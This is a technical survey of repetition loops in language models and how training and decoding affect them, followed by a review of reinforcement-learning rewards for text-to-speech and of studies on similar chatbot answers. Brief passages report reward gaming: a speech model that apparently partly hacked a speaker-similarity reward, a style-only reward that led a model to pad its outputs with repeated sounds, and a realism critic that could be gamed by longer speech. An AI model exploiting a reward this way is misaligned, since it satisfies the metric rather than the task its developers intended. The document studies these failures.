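A model's own output becomes part of the text it continues, so a phrase that has occurred several times becomes more likely to occur again. In a demonstration from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the effect is stronger for sentences that were already likely before being repeated. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, tends to produce such sentences, so it is prone to loops.

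Random sampling can end a repetition loop because it occasionally draws an unlikely token. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that top-p sampling, a common setting, can prevent this. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase and gives each expected token a probability of 0.95. With ordinary sampling, it completes another copy 60% of the time and five more copies only 8% of the time. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the expected token is the only one left at every step, so the loop is certain to continue.

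Chen and Wang tested eleven open models by repeating short texts up to 200 times and recording the probabilities. For between 71% and 100% of the texts, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 could not have broken the repetition at any point in the last ten repeats. Sampling without a threshold could still have broken it in every text. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before the threshold makes escape even harder, because a token then needs a probability of only 0.823, instead of 0.9, to exclude all others. Reward training that lowers token entropy could have a similar effect, but Chen and Wang did not compare models before and after such training.

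Repetitive training text is probably one reason language models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-2 models repeated themselves more when their training data were more repetitive. It adds that nobody had measured how much a model's architecture and size matter.

### A speech model trained against repetition

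Auto-BLEU is the share of an output's word pairs that recur within it. For example, "the dog saw the dog" scores 0.5 because two of its four word pairs are "the dog". Ordinary prose also repeats some pairs, such as "of the". Lin and colleagues set their limit at 0.1 because most continuations in real recordings scored below that.

One study used TWIST, a model that continues speech and sometimes trails off into fragments such as "possible only, easy, only, and". The researchers sampled five continuations for each prompt, transcribed them, scored them in two ways and built DPO pairs from the scores.

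One score was perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Repeated phrases are very predictable, so meaningless repetition can score well. Lin and colleagues therefore preferred the continuation with the lowest perplexity only if its auto-BLEU was at most 0.1, and rejected the one with the highest perplexity. The other score was Mistral 7B's rating of the transcript. A preferred continuation needed a rating of at least 3 out of 5 and an auto-BLEU of at most 0.1. A continuation could be rejected if its rating was 1 or its auto-BLEU was above 0.1.

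When preference pairs are chosen by perplexity, the filter prevents repetitive continuations from being preferred, but their low perplexity usually keeps them from being rejected too, so DPO rarely lowers their probability directly. When the judge chooses the pairs, repetitive continuations do appear among the rejected examples.

As a control, Lin and colleagues gave the model more next-token training on the same speech data. The results for the version with 1.3 billion parameters were:

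| Measure | Original model | More next-token training | DPO with perplexity | DPO with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-BLEU (apparently in percent) | 2.80 | 2.43 | 2.58 | 2.20 |
| Perplexity | 114.9 | 116.3 | 52.1 | 100.5 |
| GPT-4o's coherence rating, 1 to 5 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Correct choice of story ending, unrelated alternative | 69.7% | 70.7% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| Correct choice of story ending, plausible alternative | 52.7% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |

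Training on perplexity more than halved perplexity, but it barely changed coherence and reduced repetition less than ordinary training did. Training with the judge gave better results on both repetition and coherence. It is unclear how much of the drop from 2.80 to 2.20 came from the judge's ratings and how much from rejecting repetitive continuations, because every judge-based run used both.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a second round of stricter pairs, GPT-4o's rating rose from 2.70 to 3.56. In a test with 100 prompts and ten listeners for each, listeners rated the meaningfulness of the trained model's speech 3.73 out of 5 and the original model's 3.48. Real continuations, rebuilt from speech tokens, scored only 3.50, perhaps because they came from audiobooks and depended on earlier passages the listeners had not heard. Lin and colleagues reported auto-BLEU only for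 the smaller model.

### Preference pairs made from loops

A more direct approach is to collect a model's own repetitive responses and use them as rejected examples, without changing the DPO loss. Kutalev and Markoff (2024) did this for a text model with 7 billion parameters in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. They counted a response as repetitive if a string of more than 20 characters occurred at least seven times, or if one of more than 100 characters occurred at least twice in a row. They counted a response as a cycle if it repeated itself until it filled the model's context.

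The researchers searched their archive for requests that had led to such responses and generated clean responses to the same requests. This gave about 40,000 pairs. They kept about 7,000 in which the 7-billion-parameter model found both responses reasonably probable, and repeated the procedure for a larger model with about 6,000 pairs:

| Model | Cycles | Repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% → 0.42% | 11.7% → 3.55% |
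| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% → 2.42% | 20.43% → 8.71% |

The test used requests that tended to make the models loop, so the rates in everyday use were probably lower. The developers compared the models before and after training, without a control model that received the same amount of training on other pairs. But the rates fell sharply in both models, so it is likely that the pairs worked.

Developers have since tried narrower versions. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, the rejected example is the single token that starts a loop, and the preferred examples are other plausible tokens from the model's predictions at that point. The developers placed this stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. *DeLoop* (2026) applies DPO to agents that repeat the same action, training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs from the agent's own runs.

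In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (January 2026) limited repetition using auto-BLEU, which measures repetition within a reply, for a system that writes each reply before speaking it. They sampled ten written replies per turn in recorded telephone conversations. A preferred reply needed a judge's score above 6 out of 10 and an auto-BLEU below 30. A reply could be rejected if its score was below 5 or its auto-BLEU was above 30.

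Auto-BLEU fell from 68.3 to 56.5, and the share of replies that the judge scored below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. These auto-BLEU scores are far higher than those of Lin and colleagues, apparently because they were calculated differently, so only the changes within each study are informative. When Arora and colleagues added pairs chosen for audio quality and intelligibility, auto-BLEU fell only to 61.3. Each result comes from a single training run. The repetition limit applied only to the written replies, so the study does not show whether training reduced repeated sounds or speech that does not stop.

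Some replies also became generic, such as "Yeah, I know, I know." This reply is also repetitive by the measure that the training was meant to reduce, because two of its four word pairs are "I know".

### Loops in reasoning models

Loops are common in models that write long chains of reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem. They counted a response as looping if a run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the rates were:

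| Model | Main training for reasoning | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitating o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

The OpenThinker models were trained to imitate QwQ-32B but loop more often than it does, which suggests that much of the looping comes from imperfect imitation. The study's closest test of reward training is the comparison between the two Phi-4 models, which loop at almost the same rate. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning usually samples at a fairly high temperature, where loops are rare, so training rarely penalises them.

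In January 2025, DeepSeek also listed endless repetition among the faults of R1-Zero, which it had trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without SFT. This observation about one model does not show that the reward caused the repetition, since base models can loop too.

Pipis and colleagues used a controlled task to show how imitation can cause loops. They trained small models on walks through a graph in which five branches leave a central point and only one leads to the goal. At the centre, the training walks take the correct branch with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. The model learns to return but not which branch is correct, so it splits the 0.7 equally among the five branches, giving each 0.14. Returning is therefore the most likely move, and greedy decoding can choose it repeatedly. The trained model reached the goal in only 5.5%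 of greedy attempts, although a random choice of branch would succeed 20% of the time.

When the branches were shorter and the correct one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared. Most of the real models also looped more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker model looped 51% of the time on the hardest problems and 13% of the time on the easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception. They often reached the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would present it.

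A small amount of repetitive training data can make a loop harder for a model to leave. When one in a thousand training walks was an endless loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as it kept looping. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

### Training signals that favour repetition or length

The clearest evidence that a training signal can itself favour loops comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher model scores each token by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) reports that repetitive tokens received larger advantages than other tokens throughout training. These tokens had little effect while they were rare, but once they became more common, response length jumped towards the limit. The weakness resembles that of perplexity,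 because a teacher model also assigns high probability to repeated text.

A reward for correct answers does not have this weakness. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared models on mathematics and cut each response at the first detected loop. Responses from a model distilled from an external teacher were still about four times as long as those from a model trained with GRPO.

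Models trained with GRPO can produce wordy reasoning that repeats itself without reaching a conclusion. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) includes a response from a GRPO-trained model that repeatedly expresses doubt about its own reasoning and never gives the answer in the required form. A model trained with a reward that takes length into account avoids most of this on the same problem, but one pair of responses cannot show how often either behaviour occurs.

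Preference data can also favour length. In Kutalev and Markoff's data, the preferred response was longer in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task. They trained a reward model on a length-balanced version of the data and tested it on their own model's responses. When the better response was shorter, the reward model did no better than chance on eight of ten kinds of task. During PPO, responses grew longer as the reward rose, although later gains in reward had other causes. A reward model with this bias could overrate a looping response, but Kutalev and Markoff did not report loop rates after PPO.

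Developers can also subtract a penalty for repetition from the reward. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a paper on a mathematics model, used a penalty that was larger the earlier in a response the repetition began. In the paper's own comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, training was steadier with the penalty than without it.

### Breaking loops during generation

Raising the temperature removes most loops but does not correct what the model has learned. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker models rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. When the training walks in the graph task also explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

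Another option is a repetition penalty, which makes every token that has already appeared less likely, including tokens that a text needs to reuse, such as brackets in a program. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that wrote normal code at a penalty of 1.15. At 1.30, the model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, with increasingly broken syntax.

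Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested the DRY sampler on a range of models in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. The sampler penalises a token only if it would extend a copy of an earlier passage. With common settings, it subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2) from the token's logit, where n is the number of matching tokens so far. The penalty is 0.8 after two matching tokens, 4.3 after five and 70 after ten. Matching stops at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so lists and dialogue can keep their format.

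In tests on three models, DRY reduced the share of steps that extended a copied run of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A placebo that intervened equally often, but regardless of copying, left the share at 12.1%. An ordinary repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. Forbidding repeated n-grams reduced it to 4.3%, but lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics by at least ten percentage points.

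Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss with DRY on the same model. Chen and Wang, who tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, found that DRY lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Model size may explain the disagreement, but no experiment has isolated its effect. Mathematical reasoning often requires copying an expression exactly, which DRY discourages.

Chen and Wang also found that DRY misses loops in structured text, where frequent line breaks and quotation marks keep the matches short and the penalty small. They proposed a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. When this replaced DRY's penalty, accuracy stayed at the level of the default sampler and only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit, but lists contained fewer new items.

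Penalties for exact copies do little to stop a model from repeating the same content in different words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes lists that keep growing while many entries give the same answer. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, argue that token-level rules are unreliable because the model's internal states have already settled into a narrow region. They weaken the dominant patterns in the model's stored representation of earlier tokens instead. With this change, generation remained stable at an entropy of 0.8 nats per token, whereas standard decoding typically collapsed near 2.0.

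Repetition penalties and DRY use only the current context, so they cannot detect when a model gives different users the same answer.

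## Speech generation: experiments with automatic rewards and human listeners

A text-to-speech model is given the words and determines only how they are spoken. People can read a sentence well in many ways, but a reward computed from a transcript mostly doesn't reflect the differences. Developers use such rewards because a speech recogniser can score recordings without a human listener.

Generated speech can be monotonous within a single reading, when the pitch barely changes from word to word, or uniform across readings, when the model delivers a sentence the same way every time. In most listening tests, people rate how natural or expressive a single recording sounds, so the tests can detect monotony but not uniformity.

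### One training step

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models that predict speech tokens from text. Llasa-1B predicts acoustic tokens, which a decoder turns straight into audio. CosyVoice2 predicts semantic tokens, and a flow-matching model, which builds sound gradually out of random noise, supplies the detail they leave out. For each sentence, a training step runs as follows:

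1. The policy samples eight sequences of speech tokens.
2. A frozen decoder turns each sequence into audio.
3. The recogniser Whisper transcribes each recording.
4. A program compares each transcript with the original text and computes a reward.
5. GRPO converts the eight rewards into advantages and updates the language model.

The reward combines two scores. The character error rate (CER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the text. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) shows how improbable the correct text is under the recogniser, given the audio, so a low value means high confidence. Liu and colleagues convert both to a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

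R_CER = 1 − tanh(3 · CER)

R_NLL = exp(−NLL / 3)

R = 1 / ( 0.6 / R_CER + 0.4 / R_NLL )

In a hypothetical group of three readings, Whisper transcribes the first two perfectly, with NLLs of 1.5 and 3, and gets 10% of the characters wrong in the third, whose NLL is also 3. The rewards are 0.79, 0.59 and 0.52, and the advantages are 1.4, −0.4 and −1.0. GRPO would therefore make the second reading less likely, even though it was transcribed perfectly, because Whisper gave its transcript a lower probability than the first reading's.

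If the reward used only CER, the two perfect readings would tie, and a group of perfect readings would cause no update. Liu and colleagues scored about 8,000 recordings from the two original models and found that R_CER was usually exactly 1. The confidence score would then determine which readings GRPO reinforces. Liu and colleagues value the score for this finer signal, but it could narrow the range of delivery if recognisers give the highest confidence scores to conventional readings.

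Many systems also reward speaker similarity. A speaker-recognition network turns the generated speech and a reference recording into embeddings, and their cosine similarity is the score. This score measures whether the voice sounds like the right person but doesn't constrain most aspects of the delivery.

### PPO, DPO and differentiable rewards

Developers of speech models tried other methods before GRPO. Seed-TTS (2024) used PPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with rewards for speaker similarity and low word error rates. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that this mainly reduced word errors, and that PPO's additional models made training complex and unstable.

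DPO needed preference pairs instead of those models. SpeechAlign (2024) built pairs of speech-token sequences and improved its model over several rounds. Emo-DPO (2024) used pairs of emotional recordings to teach a model finer differences in emotion. Align-SLM chose its pairs by rating transcripts.

DiffRO (2025) made the reward differentiable. Sampling picks a single token, and a gradient cannot normally pass through that choice. DiffRO uses Gumbel-Softmax to replace the choice with a weighted mixture of tokens, then feeds the mixture to a network that predicts text from speech tokens. The error in the predicted text gives a gradient for every speech token, whereas GRPO gives all the tokens in a reading the same advantage. The developers have to train the prediction network first, and any bias in it carries over to the speech model.

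### A Korean call-centre voice

In September 2025, Shin, Ahn and colleagues reported in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* that GRPO with a transcription reward had made their model's speech nearly monotone. Their baseline was Llasa-1B, trained on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech and then on 18 hours of one woman speaking to customers as a call-centre manager.

They trained the baseline with GRPO on 1.6 million text prompts. The reward had the same form as that of Liu and colleagues, with the same weights of 0.6 for errors and 0.4 for recogniser confidence. A second version added speaker similarity, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

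They also trained the baseline with DPO in three rounds. In each round, the current model generated recordings, people chose the better one in each of 200 pairs, and DPO trained the model on those pairs, with the current model as the reference.

The test used 50 sentences from real call-centre conversations. In blind comparisons, 27 listeners chose the recording with the more natural pitch and flow, or declared a tie. Shin and colleagues turned the 596 votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

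| System | Character errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO, errors and confidence | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |
| Supertone | 2.98% | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs | 4.74% | 955 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91% | 849 |

The fall from 1150 to 754 implies that listeners would prefer the baseline to the GRPO model about 91% of the time. Each of the nine rated systems took part in an average of about 132 comparisons, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Pitch also varied less after GRPO, which fits what the listeners heard. The gain in accuracy was small by comparison. If the sentences averaged 40 characters, GRPO removed about 14 errors from the whole test.

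Rewarding speaker similarity did not solve the problem. Similarity scores rose, but the model often failed to stop after speaking the text, which is probably why the error rate reached 42.63%. Shin and colleagues suggest that the model had partly hacked the reward. The reward formula makes this doubtful, because if it penalised errors as steeply as that of Liu and colleagues, a reading with 43% errors could earn at most 0.25 out of 1. Unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation.

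Runaway speech can also occur without a similarity reward. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two transcription rewards under otherwise identical GRPO training, one based on ordinary Japanese spelling and the other on kana, a script that shows pronunciation. Without a KL penalty, the kana reward more than doubled the average output length within a few thousand steps, while the spelling reward changed it only moderately. With a penalty weight of 0.04, training with the kana reward left the length about the same. Shin and colleagues give no KL weight for their GRPO runs, so too weak a penalty may have contributed to their result.

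### Does the experiment favour DPO?

Shin and colleagues' results support the claim that DPO on human preferences avoided the damage GRPO did to prosody. They conclude more strongly that DPO restores natural prosody, but each series of DPO rounds started from the baseline, not from the monotone GRPO model, so there was no lost prosody to restore.

Only round 2 had a higher listener rating than the baseline. The paper describes the rating as rising to 1097 in round 1, which is higher than GRPO's rating but lower than the baseline's 1150. The 40-point lead in round 2 implies that listeners would prefer the DPO model to the baseline 56% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly, only about 17 compared those two models directly, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Choosing the best of three rounds also makes a lucky result more likely. All three rounds had more character errors than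 the baseline.

The comparison between GRPO and DPO also changes more than the optimiser. GRPO used automatic rewards and 1.6 million prompts, whereas DPO used human choices and 200 pairs per round. A model trained on so few pairs may keep its original prosody simply because training has changed it less. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, not the optimiser, but showing this would require testing GRPO with a different reward, or DPO with pairs chosen by transcription errors.

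Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, kept GRPO and changed the reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model performs lines from Chinese dramas, given a description of the scene and characters. To score style, they place the generated reading before the actor's recording of the same line and measure how well a pretrained speech model predicts the actor's speech tokens. If the two readings share a style, the actor's version should be easier to predict. The score, called MCLP, is the average log-probability of those tokens, and the reward is

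R = MCLP + 15 − 10 · CER, if CER is at most 0.2

R = 0, if CER is above 0.2

This reward is gated, so an output earns nothing unless it passes a minimum standard. With an MCLP of −4.7, a reading without errors earns 10.3 and one with 20% errors earns 8.3, but one with 21% earns zero. A zero also reduces the effect of style differences among the other readings in the group. If seven of eight readings earn about 10.3 and one earns zero, the standard deviation is 3.4, so a difference of 0.1 in style changes the advantage by only 0.03. With GRPO, the model therefore mostly learns to avoid unintelligible speech at first, and style matters more once every reading passes the gate.

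Ren and colleagues then removed each part of the reward in turn. In the results below, the error rates come from tests in which the model also heard the earlier dialogue, and the ratings, from 0.5 to 5, are for style and portrayal of the role:

| Model | Character errors | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 3.3% | 3.18 |
| GRPO, errors only | 0.8% | 2.33 |
| GRPO, style only | 61.1% | 1.15 |
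| GRPO, both | 1.1% | 3.58 |

When the reward was based only on errors, speech became more accurate but flatter, as in the Korean experiment. When it was based only on style, the model added repeated sounds to the ends of its readings, which raised the style score but ruined the speech. The combined reward improved both accuracy and the listeners' ratings. These results are better evidence than the Korean experiment that the reward causes the flattening, because the algorithm stayed the same. The listening test covered only 30 cases, but 48 people rated them.

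Rewarding accuracy need not make speech much flatter. Suppose half of a model's readings are expressive and half are flat, and the recogniser makes mistakes on 10% of the expressive ones and 2% of the flat ones. Removing every reading with a mistake would leave a set that is 48% expressive. A larger shift suggests that penalising an expressive reading for an error also makes similar, error-free readings less likely, because they depend on the same parameters.

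Transcription rewards do not always make speech less natural. Liu and colleagues used nearly the same reward as Shin and colleagues, yet listeners rated CosyVoice2 as more natural after training in all four languages tested. Its English rating rose from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5. On Llasa-1B, the model Shin and colleagues started from, GRPO cut the Chinese character error rate from 7.73% to 1.30% but did not significantly change naturalness.

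The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used at most 4,000 sentences and a KL weight of 0.1, so their policies probably changed much less than one trained on 1.6 million prompts. The original models also differed. Removing mispronunciations can make speech sound more natural, but a voice already tuned to real conversations has less room to improve and can lose more of its expression. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

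### Diversity between readings

None of these listening tests measured whether a model reads the same sentence in different ways. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) developed a measure for this in *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*. They generated five readings of each sentence in the same voice with different random seeds, and 20 graduate students rated how much each pair differed in pitch, rhythm and stress. The dataset contains 1,000 recordings from seven systems.

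Their automatic measure, DS-WED, converts two recordings into sequences of speech tokens and counts the fewest substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, 7 7 7 12 12 31 becomes 7 7 12 12 12 31 with one substitution, so the distance is 1. Longer sounds take up more tokens, so the measure reflects timing as well as the character of the sounds.

DS-WED had an average correlation of 0.77 with the listeners' ratings. A common measure of pitch difference reached only 0.30, so much of what people hear as a different delivery comes from something other than pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements of the recordings reached 0.27, so an audio model may be a poor source of rewards for prosodic variety even if it transcribes speech well.

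Yang and colleagues then tested two systems before and after DPO training aimed at intelligibility. On audiobook sentences, CosyVoice 2's average distance between readings fell from 134.3 to 109.1, or 19%. MaskGCT's fell by only 3%. That system fills in masked speech tokens over several passes instead of writing them in order. The losses on a second test set were almost the same. Using DPO therefore does not by itself prevent a loss of prosodic diversity, and the size of the loss depends on more than the choice of algorithm.

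Some of the loss may be harmless. A mispronounced word changes the speech tokens, so readings with fewer mistakes will also be more alike. The measure also adds up edits without dividing by the length of the recording, so the score falls if training makes speech shorter. Timing has a large effect on the score too. When the researchers varied the speed of readings from another system, F5-TTS, its score rose by 27% on the audiobook sentences.

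### Rewards for realistic delivery

By 2026, developers had begun to include delivery in the reward. Several systems sounded more natural as a result, but their developers did not measure diversity between readings, even when they rewarded it.

Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, trained a multilingual speech model using GRPO with a KL penalty and the reward

R = λ₁ · R_content + λ₂ · R_duration + λ₃ · R_diversity + λ₄ · R_prosody

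where the λs are weights. The content score comes from a recogniser that reads speech tokens directly, so the developers don't have to produce audio during this stage. The duration score discourages unusually long or short outputs, and the prosody score favours plausible pauses and steady progress through the text. The diversity score is there to discourage "mechanical collapse", but the paper gives no formula for it.

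Xiang and colleagues report that pushing error rates lower consistently made speech less natural and expressive, so they accepted slightly more errors. They publish no figures for this trade-off, but their account agrees with the results of Shin and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues. In a listening test, the new model's win rate for natural prosody was 55.6%, compared with 42.9% for its predecessor. The new model also had a different tokeniser and different training data, and nobody tested it without the diversity score, so it is not possible to tell from this result whether that score made readings more varied or more natural.

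The developers also leave extreme failures, such as repetition or a missing stop token, out of the GRPO updates. This keeps a few very bad outputs from dominating an update, but GRPO then doesn't directly make those failures less likely. A second training signal, based on DiffRO, applies only to outputs with an advantage of at least zero.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, took a different approach with Audio8-TTS, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They first used GRPO with a reward for accuracy and speaker similarity:

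R_fidelity = 0.7 · (1 − WER / 2) + 0.3 · (SIM / 0.85)

WER is the word error rate, SIM is the speaker similarity, and the program limits each bracketed term to between 0 and 1. One wrong word in twenty lowers the reward about as much as a 0.05 drop in similarity. They then continued GRPO with an added score from a "realism critic", a network that compares generated speech with a person's recording of the same sentence.

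To train the critic, Cai and colleagues had listeners rank six speech systems that read the same sentences in the same voices. Human recordings ranked highest. The critic was trained on examples from four of the systems and learned to reproduce their ranking.

A critic can learn to recognise each system by some artefact instead of scoring how natural it sounds. To discourage this, the researchers made versions of each recording with progressively shorter pauses and trained the critic to give them lower scores. For versions with no pauses left, the training penalised any remaining difference between the systems' scores. The critic also ranked the two systems left out of its training consistently with the listeners' judgements.

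Teaching the critic to value pauses created a new loophole, because a model could earn a higher score by speaking for longer. Cai and colleagues therefore added a duration cost:

u = max( 0, log( ρ / 1.35 ) )

where ρ is the length of the generated speech divided by that of the human recording. They also cap the cost at a maximum value. Speech up to 35% longer than the human version costs nothing, while speech twice as long has a cost of 0.39 if the cap is higher than that. The program centres and scales these costs within each group and subtracts them from the advantages. It adjusts the weight of the cost so that about 15% of the sampled readings exceed the limit.

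Average duration stayed within 6% of its initial value on a fixed test set. Across nine languages, the average error rate fell from 5.41% after SFT to 5.01% after the accuracy and similarity stage and 4.86% after the realism stage. In a blind listening test, the final model had a substantially higher Elo rating than the two earlier versions, which were rated similarly. Cai and colleagues do not publish the ratings. GRPO for accuracy and similarity therefore had no clear effect on how natural this model sounded.

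The critic compares every reading with one human performance. If a sentence works equally well as a calm remark or an excited one, the reward favours whichever version the speaker recorded. The style reward of Ren and colleagues has the same limitation. Such rewards can make individual readings more expressive while making repeated readings of the same sentence more alike, but neither study tested for this.

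A learned reward can fail even with a KL penalty and a separate intelligibility score. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a Cantonese model speak in a way that suits older people. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once for older listeners and once in a neutral news style. The researchers trained a reward model to score the recordings for older listeners higher, combined its score with a pronunciation score and ran GRPO with a KL weight of 0.1.

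The policy exaggerated the professionals' slow delivery. Average silence per recording rose from 5.4 to 11.5 seconds, and listeners' ratings fell from 3.55 to 2.70 out of 5. Pitch varied more than in the professionals' recordings, so this was a different failure from the monotone Korean voice.

Han and colleagues then added the policy's own recordings to the reward model's training data, ranking them below the professionals' recordings but above the neutral ones. They alternated between updating the reward model and updating the policy. After a further stage with new texts, the rating reached 3.78 and silence returned to 5.4 seconds. Only eight older people took part, and they rated how much they liked the speech, not how varied it was.

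### Emphasis and pauses

Some rewards target one feature of prosody. Li, Rech and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, rewarded a model for stressing the words marked in the text. Their system generates a whole recording at once, so a separate network must first choose its length. GRPO trained only this duration network, which sampled 16 possible lengths for each sentence. The reward was

R = −3 · WER + SIM + balanced accuracy

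Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on words that should be stressed and the accuracy on words that should not. If the stress in "Your appointment is on Tuesday" belongs on the last word, a reading with no stress gets four of the five words right. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, so the model gains little by avoiding stress.

GRPO raised the F1 score for emphasis, which penalises both missed and misplaced stresses, from 0.67 to 0.75. Slowing all speech by 10%, without the duration network, gave 0.71, so slower speech alone does not explain the gain. Listeners preferred the emphasis after GRPO in 43.7% of comparisons and the emphasis before it in 30.0%, with no preference in the rest. Ratings of how human the speech sounded barely changed.

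Li and colleagues present the emphasis reward as a way to avoid the monotony that Shin and colleagues found. Correct stress requires some variation within a sentence, but a model could stress the right word the same way every time. The policy also controlled only the length of each recording, so the experiment provides little evidence about a language model that chooses every speech token.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained *M5-TTS*, a model with 50 million parameters, using feedback on pauses and pronunciation. One reward depends on whether the gaps between characters have suitable lengths, with different limits at punctuation marks. Another measures speaker similarity. The program normalises these two rewards separately within each group before adding them. If every reading in a group has the same similarity score, only the pauses affect this part of the advantage.

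For pronunciation, the system compares the errors at each character across the group and assigns an advantage to the speech tokens for that character. Part of any penalty goes to earlier characters in the same clause, because the error may have started there. A good reading with one mispronounced word receives most of its penalty near that word, whereas ordinary GRPO would penalise its rhythm and intonation as well. This could help preserve expressive readings that contain a small mistake, but the developers did not test this.

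They judged naturalness with an internal model trained on about 100,000 human preferences. It scored M5-TTS higher than another small system, MOSS-TTS-Nano, in about 85% of comparisons. The two systems differ in much more than their rewards, so this result does not show what the pause reward or the local feedback contributed.

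## Observations of chatbots in use

Most people use chatbots from companies that publish neither the base model nor the training records. Outside researchers can only send prompts to these chatbots and compare the answers with one another, with other chatbots' answers or with what people write. Such studies cover many more models than training experiments do. They often find that answers to open-ended questions are similar, even across companies, but they rarely show how much of the similarity comes from reward training.

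### The same ideas from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper covers in detail. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers for each model and request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

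Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same one, word for word.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 2,150 answers from 43 models, shared by the original team. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, alongside many other rare comparisons. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the models still relied heavily on one idea. At that rate, two answers picked at random will both mention a river 81%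 of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. When the researchers paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. This suggests that the models repeat ideas, but less than the original baseline implies. The comparison is rough, because the 61% comes from answers by the same model and appears to count averages per request, whereas the new baseline counts individual pairs of answers drawn from many models.

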